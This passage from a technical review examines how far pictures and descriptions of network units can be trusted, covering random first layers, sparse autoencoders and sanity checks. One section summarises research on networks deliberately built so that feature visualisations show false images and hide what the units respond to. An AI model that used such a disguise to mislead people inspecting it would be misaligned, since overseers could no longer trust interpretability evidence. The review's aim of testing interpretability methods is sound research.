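| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG11, true labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG11, before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Before training, the profile is roughly flat, because random filters respond about equally to every component. Training produces a peak at medium detail and makes the filters less sensitive to the coarsest and finest patterns.

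A network trained on random labels ends up with almost the same profile as one trained on real labels, even though it has no categories to recognise and can only memorise which label goes with which image. So usefulness for recognising objects may not explain the emphasis on medium detail, even though lighting affects the coarsest patterns and noise affects the finest.

Chowers and Weiss also trained VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10 with the first layer frozen at its random starting values. This made almost no difference to the deeper networks' training or validation accuracy, so the later layers must have adapted to the random filters. The energy profile that the first layer reliably learns when it is trained is therefore not necessary for these networks' accuracy. The result applies only to the first layer, since a fully random network, like the one Baradad and colleagues tested,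 gives much poorer features.

### Why training tends towards whitening

To explain the consistency, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network with no nonlinearity. It applies its filters at every position, averages each filter's results over the image and adds up the averages to predict the label. They assume that the labels are unrelated to any single principal component. This is nearly true of real data. In CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the correlations between labels and components were close to zero.

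Even so, any finite dataset contains small chance correlations, and training fits them. The chance covariance between component i of the patches and the labels is proportional to λᵢ, the standard deviation of the patches along that component. The least-squares weight is this covariance divided by the variance, λᵢ², so it is proportional to 1/λᵢ. Whitening also multiplies each component by 1/λᵢ, so with unlimited training the filters would whiten the image.

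Gradient descent approaches these weights at different speeds. At each step, the distance left to go along component i shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλᵢ², where η is the learning rate. After t steps, ignoring a constant factor and a remainder from the random starting weights,

eᵢ = [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ] / λᵢ.

With η = 0.05 and three components whose standard deviations are 4, 1 and 0.25, the formula gives:

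| Training steps | Coarse (λ = 4) | Medium (λ = 1) | Fine (λ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

After one step, the filters respond mostly to coarse detail. After 20 steps, they respond most strongly to medium detail, as in real networks, and with unlimited training they would respond most strongly to fine detail. According to this theory, the level of detail that the filters respond to most strongly depends on when training stops, not on which details are useful for recognition.

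The formula also fits nonlinear networks well. Its correlation with their measured profiles was 0.90 on ImageNet, 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA, compared with about 0.1 for random filters. Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps that fitted best, so the close fit is partly due to that choice. But the formula also predicted how the profile would change when they strengthened or weakened one component in all the images.

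Trained first layers partly whiten their input, as the theory predicts. In the original images, pixels ten positions apart have a correlation above 0.5. After a trained first layer, outputs at that distance have a correlation of about 0.2, while random filters leave the original correlation almost unchanged.

Labels can affect the profile if they depend on the right property of the images. Chowers and Weiss sorted the CIFAR-10 images by their energy in the 15th component, divided them into ten equal groups and used the groups as labels. The profile of a network trained on these labels was almost uncorrelated with that of a network trained on random labels. Ordinary object labels have so little effect because they are nearly unrelated to the energy in any one component.

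### Identical profiles, different pictures

The energy profile leaves out much of what a person sees in a filter. If two pixels have equal variance and tend to brighten together, their principal components are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. One network could have the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are two dots. Another could have (1, 1)/√2, a blob that covers the whole image, and (1, −1)/√2, an edge.

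The squared dot product of each dot with each component is ½, so e₁² = e₂² = ½(½ + ½) = ½. For the blob and the edge, e₁² = ½(1 + 0) = ½ and e₂² = ½(0 + 1) = ½. The two networks therefore have identical profiles, although one has only dots and the other has a blob and an edge.

The same is true whenever one set of filters is a rotation of another. Chowers and Weiss chose such a measure deliberately, because rotating a set of filters does not change the information it passes on. But a correlation of 0.99 between two profiles therefore does not show that the filters look alike. The profiles for true and random labels show that both kinds of training favour the same level of detail, but not that both produce the same blobs or edges.

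The simplified network is an extreme example. Its output is a plain sum over filters, so every filter receives the same correction at each training step. If the starting weights are tiny, all the filters become nearly identical. The formula can still fit a real network with many different filters, because the profile averages over them.

A difference between two profiles is more informative, because it shows that one set of filters is not a rotation of the other. The near-zero correlations between trained and untrained networks are therefore good evidence that training changed the filters.

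### What carries over to unsupervised models

Researchers can calculate an energy profile for an unsupervised model, but the formula for linear networks may not apply. The formula assumes that the training target is unrelated to the components of the patch, whereas an autoencoder's target is the patch itself.

A linear denoising autoencoder, for example, has the opposite bias. Pretorius and colleagues showed that it best preserves the directions with the most variance. If the encoder and decoder share their weights and there are enough units, this ordering also determines the energy profile. For the three components in the table, with a noise variance of 1, the values of eᵢ² would be in the ratio 0.94 to 0.50 to 0.06. Such a network responds most to coarse detail, however long it trains.

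The measure is also of little use for the best-known unsupervised filters, which are learned from whitened photographs. Any full set of perpendicular filters of length 1 has an exactly flat profile, so the measure, like principal component analysis on whitened data, cannot distinguish edges, waves and single pixels from one another.

The image statistics and the training procedure can produce much the same filters in every run, even if the network would work as well without them. Their consistency is therefore not evidence that they are useful, and researchers have to test that separately, for instance by freezing a random first layer.

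### A random first layer without labels

Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, froze the first layer at its random starting values to make training more stable. They were training vision transformers with MoCo v3, a contrastive method. The gradient would suddenly jump in the first layer, then tens of steps later in the last layers, and accuracy would drop.

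They measured quality by training a linear classifier on the network's outputs for ImageNet. After 100 passes through the data at the highest learning rate, the network with random patch filters reached 73.4% accuracy, 1.7 percentage points more than the network with learned filters. At lower learning rates, where training was more stable, the gain was only 0.4 to 0.6 points. The best result with learned filters in these experiments was 72.6%, from a run with a smaller batch.

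Random filters also raised the accuracy of three other methods that train without labels, by 0.8 points for SimCLR, 1.3 points for BYOL and 0.6 points for SwAV (from 65.8% to 66.4%). With longer training, the MoCo v3 network with random filters reached 76.5% after 300 passes through the data and 76.7% after 600.

Freezing the random filters only removes options, because a network free to change them could also have kept them. The result therefore does not mean that random filters are better than edge detectors. Chen and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is optimisation. They also note that the network can still become unstable at high learning rates and that the first layer is probably not the root cause.

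Random filters work here because they lose no information. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours has 768 values, and the first layer turns it into 768 numbers. A random matrix of that size is almost certain to be invertible, so the later layers still receive everything in the patch, though in scrambled form.

Smaller networks lack this safeguard. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that learned patch filters gave higher accuracy than random ones in ViT-Tiny, again with MoCo v3, and that instability was not the main problem at this size. ViT-Tiny keeps only 192 numbers per patch, so a random first layer discards three quarters of the directions regardless of what they contain, whereas training can determine which directions a learned layer keeps. This explanation fits both results, but the paper does not test it.

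### One layer, many ways to get filters

The choice of filters should matter more when there are no later layers to make up for a bad choice. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, studied this case with four unsupervised methods: sparse autoencoders, sparse RBMs, k-means clustering and Gaussian mixtures, a probabilistic relative of k-means. They trained each method on small patches from CIFAR-10 and applied its filters across every image. They added up the outputs within each quarter of the image and gave the four sets of totals to a linear classifier.

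Although k-means is only a clustering method, on whitened patches it learned sharply localised filters very similar to those of the autoencoder and the RBM. Coates and colleagues conclude that whitening makes such filters easy to learn. Edge-like filters are therefore weak evidence for any particular learning method.

Whitening visibly changed the filters of all four methods, but it was crucial to accuracy only for the two clustering methods. Its effect on the accuracy of the autoencoder and the RBM was ambiguous. The RBM clearly benefited when it had 100 filters, but not when it had many more. Increasing the number of filters from 100 to 1,600 generally improved every method's accuracy. With 4,000 filters, k-means classified 79.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, which was then the best published result on that dataset.

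Coates (2012), in *Demystifying Unsupervised Feature Learning*, gives the test results for networks with 1,600 filters on whitened patches of 6 × 6 pixels:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| K-means, graded outputs | 77.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4% |
| Sparse RBM | 72.4% |
| K-means, one active unit | 68.6% |

The two k-means networks learn their filters the same way and differ only in how they calculate their outputs. In the simple version, the unit whose filter is closest to the patch outputs 1 and the rest output 0. In the graded version, each unit outputs the amount by which its distance from the patch is below average, or 0 if it is above average. If four filters are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, so the simple version gives 1, 0, 0, 0 and the graded version gives 2, 1, 0, 0. The graded version scored 9.3 percentage points higher, a larger gap than between any two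 learning methods in the table, and a picture of the filters would not show this change.

The network also scored lower when it applied its filters at wider spacing. Moving them two pixels at a time instead of one lowered the score by at least three points, and moving them four lowered it by at least five.

Coates then separated the source of the filters from the way the network uses them. He took filters from several learning methods and from two sources that involve no learning, random numbers and randomly picked patches of the training images. He calculated the outputs of each set in two ways, with full sparse coding and with a soft threshold, which takes the dot product of filter and patch, subtracts a constant and sets anything below zero to zero. The table gives the best cross-validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 1,600 filters in every case.

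| Source of the filters | Sparse coding outputs | Soft threshold outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Randomly chosen patches | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 76.5% | 76.7% |
| Sparse RBM | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| Sparse coding | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| K-means variant | 78.7% | 78.9% |
| Matching pursuit, up to ten components per patch | 79.0% | 79.4% |

Filters made of random numbers did worst in both columns, so the choice of filters does matter in a network with one layer. With the soft threshold, they scored 3.5 to 6.2 points below the learned filters. But patches cut straight from the images scored at most 1.3 points below the learned filters with that encoding, and they beat the autoencoder's filters. Most of the improvement over random numbers came from using filters that resemble pieces of photographs, whether or not the network had learned them.

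Random filters did better than some learned filters paired with a poor encoding. The k-means variant scored 71.4% with its usual output rule, in which one unit responds to each patch, and 78.9% with the soft threshold.

How much random numbers hurt accuracy also depends on the task. On NORB, a set of images of toys on cluttered backgrounds, the soft threshold gave 93.1% with random numbers, 93.6% with random patches, 93.5% with sparse coding filters and 92.6% with the k-means variant. Random numbers therefore did better than the k-means variant, one of the two learned sets.

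### Random filters and the visual cortex

Researchers can judge a first layer by classification, but since Olshausen and Field they have also judged its filters by their resemblance to cells in V1. If learning causes this resemblance, a trained network should match V1 better than an untrained one.

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, April 2026) reported the opposite. The study compared an untrained network with the same network trained with four different learning rules. One was backpropagation, the standard method, which adjusts every layer to reduce errors on the labels. Two others, predictive coding and a rule based on the timing of nerve impulses, adjust the filters using local activity instead.

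The networks were small, with three convolutional layers of 3 × 3 filters, and learned from 8,000 CIFAR-10 images of 32 × 32 pixels. Leutenegger then gave them 720 photographs of objects at 224 × 224 pixels and compared their responses with brain scans of three people who had viewed the same photographs. For every pair of photographs, he calculated how much a network's responses differed and how much the activity in V1 differed, then correlated the two lists of differences.

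The untrained network had a correlation of 0.053, and the one trained with backpropagation had 0.022. The other learning rules had correlations between 0.009 and 0.027. All these correlations were tiny, but so was the agreement between one person's scans and the average of the other two people's scans, at 0.051.

Leutenegger also measured how Gabor-like the first-layer filters were by dividing the peak of each filter's frequency spectrum by the spectrum's average. This ratio averaged 1.99 for backpropagation and 1.73 for random weights, each with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The averages for the other learning rules fell between 1.73 and 1.82. Filters from all five networks, including the one with random weights, looked like patches of opposing colours. A 3 × 3 pixel filter hardly has room for a Gabor pattern, so the score would be more informative for larger filters.

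Predictive coding had the same average score as random weights because it barely changed the first layer. Leutenegger (2026) notes in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* that it moved the layer's weights by only about 2% of their starting length.

That follow-up, from August, also showed that the untrained network's advantage disappeared when the networks received the photographs at 32 × 32 pixels, the size used in training. Each photograph's average brightness alone matched V1 as well as the untrained network did, with a score of 0.054. Gabor-like responses did not guarantee a good match either. The early responses of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet were about ten times more similar to those of a Gabor filter bank than the untrained network's were, yet they matched V1 less well.

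In November, Leutenegger (2026, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*) traced the original result to how the analysis had scaled the brain data. Each scan measures many small volumes of tissue, called voxels, and some respond more strongly than others to every image. Suppose three voxels have average responses of 10, 20 and 30. One photograph produces 11, 20 and 29, and another produces 9, 20 and 31. The two patterns have a correlation of 1 because both follow the averages. Subtracting the averages leaves (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), which have a correlation of −1.

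The April analysis had left such a shared pattern in the data. Removing it reduced the untrained network's advantage from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger then predicted that leaving the pattern in would create the same advantage in a second dataset, with eight people, and it did for all eight. With that dataset's standard scaling, none of 28 ways of comparing the differences favoured the untrained network. In the original dataset, however, the untrained network still leads if the analysis measures differences by Euclidean distance, and Leutenegger has no explanation for this.

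Another test avoids the scaling problem by predicting each voxel's response from the outputs of the network's first layer. The trained network did better than the untrained one in both datasets. In the larger dataset, the typical correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.395, compared with 0.342 for the untrained network. Learning therefore seems to bring the first layer closer to V1, contrary to the April headline. But coarse maps of brightness and contrast, which use no learned filters, did better than either network, at 0.417.

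## Beyond the first layer: when a picture of a unit misleads

A first-layer unit has one weight per pixel, but a second-layer unit has one weight per first-layer unit, and those units have no natural arrangement in rows and columns. Drawn as a square, the second-layer weights would look like noise whatever the unit detected.

Tracing the weights back to the pixels only partly solves the problem, because there is a nonlinearity between the layers. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two first-layer units have the filters (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each unit outputs the dot product of its filter with the image, or zero if the dot product is negative. A second-layer unit that adds their outputs computes |x₁ − x₂|, so it detects an edge whichever side is lighter. But tracing its weights back to the pixels means adding the two filters, which gives (0, 0), so the picture of the unit is blank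 grey.

Searching for the unit's preferred input works better here but is still incomplete. Among images of length 1, (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) both give the highest response, 1.41, so a picture of one does not show that the unit responds equally to the other.

### Pictures of deeper units

Erhan and colleagues compared three ways of picturing deeper units in two unsupervised networks with three hidden layers each. One was a deep belief network (DBN), a stack of RBMs, and the other was a stack of denoising autoencoders. They trained both on 2.5 million digits, made by slightly distorting MNIST images, and on small patches of whitened photographs. The table describes the pictures for second-layer units of the DBN trained on digits.

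| Method | Procedure | Typical picture |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Add up the 100 most strongly connected first-layer filters, each multiplied by its weight | Parts of what the optimised image shows |
| Optimised image | Start from random pixels and repeatedly change them to raise the unit's input, keeping the image at a typical length | A sharper pattern, more like part of an image |
| Average sample | Hold the unit on, let the DBN generate images and average them | A digit, or two digits overlaid |

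The average samples look like whole digits partly because the other units help generate them. An optimised image may therefore be a better guide to what one unit detects. However, Erhan and colleagues had no objective measure for comparing the methods, and a sharper picture is not necessarily more accurate.

A simpler option is to look through a dataset for the images that excite a unit most, but it is hard to decide how many to look at and to tell what they have in common.

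To test the optimised images, the researchers started the search from nine random images for each unit. Most searches ended with roughly the same pattern, and each pattern mainly excited its own unit. This surprised them, because a third-layer unit's response is a complicated function of the pixels. But when they used photograph patches of 20 × 20 pixels instead of 12 × 12, the searches no longer ended with the same pattern.

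Even when every search gives the same picture, that picture can mix different things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a unit deep in a photograph classifier whose optimised image blended a yellow dog with a bathtub, apparently wherever the search started. The clarity of a picture also depends on the search method. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) obtained more recognisable images by adding regularisation, which favours some kinds of image over others.

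Pictures of deeper units can still correct a false impression from the first layer. When trained on photographs, the DBN's first-layer filters did not look Gabor-like, unlike the denoising autoencoder's. Erhan and colleagues write that they might have dismissed the DBN because of this, but the optimised images for its second layer included Gabor-like patterns and gratings.

### The same digits, one layer further up

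In *Unsupervised End-to-End Training with a Self-Defined Target* (2024), Liu, Laydevant and colleagues used optimised images to explain why an extra layer improved an unsupervised network on MNIST. For each digit image, their method picks the output units with the strongest responses and trains the network to push those units towards 1 and the rest towards 0. A correction ensures that every unit is picked about equally often. They compared a network that connected the pixels directly to 2,000 output units with one that had 2,000 hidden units in between.

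After training, the researchers labelled each output unit with the digit it responded to most strongly. The one-layer network then classified 95.8% of the test digits correctly, and the two-layer network 96.6%. The optimised images for the two-layer network had clearer outlines and stronger contrast, while those for the one-layer network sometimes lacked part of the digit.

Liu and colleagues see this as an explanation for the higher accuracy, but the evidence is thin. They show 20 of the 2,000 output units from each network, chosen for their strong responses, and did not check whether units with clearer pictures made fewer mistakes.

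Their pictures of the weights are more informative. The first-layer weights looked like individual handwritten digits in the one-layer network but like pieces of digits in the two-layer network, even though its output units still responded most strongly to whole digits. Adding a layer also changed how the first-layer weights looked in the denoising networks of Burger and colleagues.

### Random directions that look like stroke detectors

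Using real images avoids the artificial look of an optimised image but creates another problem. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched images that a network had not been trained on for those that most excited single units deep in the network. They then did the same for random directions, which combine the outputs of every unit in the layer. If φ(x) is the list of the layer's outputs for image x, a single unit's output is one entry, and the response along a random direction v is the dot product φ(x)·v.

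Both kinds of search produced rows of similar images. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the researchers described one unit as sensitive to a diagonal straight stroke and one random mixture of units as sensitive to a round stroke at the upper right. They found the same with AlexNet on photographs. They concluded that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of units.

Random directions might look meaningful because a trained classifier tends to give similar outputs for images of the same class. The images furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other. One of the rows for single units and one of the rows for random directions consist almost entirely of 2s. Any set of 2s shares several strokes, and an observer can easily pick one and name the unit after it.

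Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows by eye, which could miss a difference in degree. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) instead measured how well each unit's responses overlapped with labelled concepts in photographs. Randomly rotating a layer of AlexNet, which mixes its units without losing information, significantly reduced the number of matches. For most concepts, the best single unit also matched better than the best mixture. Single units in that layer are therefore somewhat special in a way that a row of top images is too crude to show.

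Clear filters also reveal little about how a network can fail. Szegedy and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 400 units on MNIST until its first-layer filters were of very high quality, then added a classifier without changing the filters. The resulting network misclassified 1.9% of the test digits. But changes calculated to cause errors, averaging 0.086 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused an error of 0.8%.

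### Networks built to produce false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose optimised images have nothing to do with how they process photographs. They started with Inception-V1, a photograph classifier, and changed its output units. To disguise a unit that responds to feathers, for example, they:

1. Trained a small detector to distinguish photographs from the artificial images that appear during a search.
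2. Passed on the feather unit's response when the detector recognised a photograph.
3. Passed on the response of a unit for donuts otherwise.

One manipulated unit responds to feathers in photographs, but the image optimised to activate it shows a donut. Researchers could make the optimised images show any pattern they liked, including the Mona Lisa. When they disguised the whole output layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

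Their other method needs no detector. In ResNet-50, they added extra units with negative biases strong enough to keep the units inactive on every training image. The search for an optimised image activates units much more strongly than photographs do, so the extra units switch on during the search and determine the resulting image. All 512 units in one layer ended up with nearly identical optimised images, and the network's accuracy did not change.

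Ordinary training arguably has no reason to produce such disguises, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that deliberate deception may rarely be realistic. They therefore also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. In each layer, they compared the activity that an image optimised for a class produces with the activity that photographs of that class produce. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

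The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The optimised image of a cat therefore excites the cat unit by a largely different route from photographs of cats. This is much better evidence about ordinary networks than the disguised networks are, although it covers only the output units of one network trained with labels. The result undermines the use of the image to explain how the network processes photographs, but it leaves open whether the image correctly shows what the unit prefers.

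The researchers also proved that someone can know where a function is highest and lowest and still know little about its values in between. For example, suppose one first-layer unit has the weights (3, 0.1) and another has (0.1, 3), with pixels ranging from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Both units give their highest response, 3.1, when both pixels are white, and their lowest, 0, when both are black. But if only the left pixel is white, the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 0.1.

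A researcher can tell what a first-layer unit detects by looking at its weights. This doesn't work for deeper units, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

If meaningful patterns correspond to directions, as Szegedy's group suspected, researchers need a way to find them. They now usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its basic version minimises essentially the same loss as sparse coding with an ℓ1 penalty, but it reconstructs the activity of a layer inside a trained network instead of an image patch. An encoder calculates the coefficients in one step. Each component, usually called a feature, is a direction in the layer's activity, so it has no pixels to display.

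Researchers instead collect the inputs that activate a feature most and ask a language model to describe what those inputs have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict which other inputs activate the feature. Better predictions give the feature a higher interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score shows that the network has learned something. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model new random numbers for every word, which left no consistent pattern to find.

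In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was larger in the smaller models. The scores may overlap because random weights preserve structure already present in the text. If the input is a sparse sum of patterns, x = Dz, with the patterns in D and their coefficients in z, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, a sparse sum with the same coefficients. A random first layer can preserve the information in an image patch in much the same way.

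The trained and random models differed more in their features than in their scores. In the trained models, features responded to a wider variety of words in deeper layers, while most features in the random models continued to respond to one word or a few.

Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* blamed the result on the method of evaluation rather than on SAEs. They argued that a feature that responds to a single word is the easiest kind to describe and predict, so it scores well even if the network has learned nothing. They cited a control that Anthropic ran in 2023, in which an SAE trained on a random one-layer model found many single-word features, but the company's researchers could make little sense of the others.

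Heap and colleagues do not dispute this. They say only that high average scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found learned features, and their own measurements of word variety support the commenters' explanation.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. In one version, they kept each component close to its random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). On a trained language model, this SAE scored an average of 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

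That restriction is looser than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to that starting point. For comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Stricter versions did worse. With completely fixed random components, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance in the activity, versus 85% with ordinary training. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

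The same researchers also tested SAEs on artificial activity made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE recovered only the common ones, 7% to 9% of all the features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. In this setup, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the activity without finding most of the features.

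### Tests that support stronger claims

A researcher may use a picture or description of a unit to claim that the unit responds to a pattern, that the data are built from such patterns, or that the network relies on them. Four tests provide better evidence than appearance, and they support different claims.

| Test | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| Predict responses to held-out images | The unit responds to the pattern |
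| Remove or alter the unit | The network relies on the unit |
| Repeat the analysis on an untrained network | None of the three directly, but it shows whether training produced the result |
| Repeat the training from other random starts | The data are built from the patterns, though only weakly |

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) applied this test to SAEs trained on three image models, including DINOv2. For each feature, they took the ten images that activated it most, divided each into 16 squares and had a captioning model describe every square. A language model used five of the images to work out what the feature detects. It then predicted the activation of every square in the five held-out images and in five random images.

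The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset. In one combination, shuffling the captions lowered the correlation from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depended on what was in the images. The SAE with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest correlation, so better reconstruction did not always mean a higher correlation.

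A low score could still come from the captions, which leave out much of what is in a picture. The researchers therefore ran a small survey on 14 images, and people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The test also uses only random images and those that draw the strongest responses, so it may miss a feature whose moderate responses have a different cause.

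One way to test a unit's role is to remove or alter it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes this approach for image classifiers and generators, and *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) uses it to study how much single units contribute to classification. If accuracy falls when a unit is removed, the network was using it, but if accuracy stays the same, other units may have made up for the loss.

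Neither outcome shows that the unit's picture was right. To connect the picture with the outcome, a researcher also has to change the pattern in the image. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied a network that identifies aircraft, blurring parts of the photographs and separately suppressing SAE features, and measured how each change affected the scores for different aircraft. Several features matched recognisable parts of aircraft, but some responded to more than one kind of pattern.

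Successful editing does not prove that an SAE has found the network's own features either. Korznikov and colleagues copied feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" in a language model, to change the country the model gives for Paris but not the language. On a score that rewards both, ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and SAEs with fixed random components still scored 0.57 to 0.62. The procedure learns which of the 73,728 features to copy, so it has many directions to choose from even when they are random.

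How much better trained networks do than untrained ones can depend on the measure. When Liu and colleagues assigned each output unit to a numeral, their trained networks were far more accurate than untrained ones. When they trained a linear classifier on the outputs with all the MNIST labels, the untrained networks were about as accurate as the trained ones, so the classifier's accuracy alone would have been little evidence of what unsupervised training had added. Pictures of units need the same control. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* compares the preferred inputs of trained units with those of randomised units.

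If a network's activity consists of a fixed set of patterns, SAEs trained from different random starts should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across runs. So at least some of the features must depend on the random start as well as the data.

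A poor dictionary can also score high on agreement. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), plain sparse coding on the image model CLIP scored 0.72 on one measure of agreement, higher than the 0.66 for an improved method. But the plain dictionary contained more than 9,000 duplicates, and only a quarter of its components were usable. The improved one had about one duplicate, and all its components were usable.

A conclusion about a whole model can be more stable than its individual features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared how interpretable people found the features of six image models, then repeated the comparison using only the features that had a reasonably close match in a second run. Typical scores changed by at most 0.033, and the two models trained with labels still ranked above the other four.

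Even two closely matched features may affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) examines a stricter test, which is to remove each feature in turn and compare the effects. Matching effects would be evidence that both runs found something the network relies on, rather than an artifact of one dictionary.
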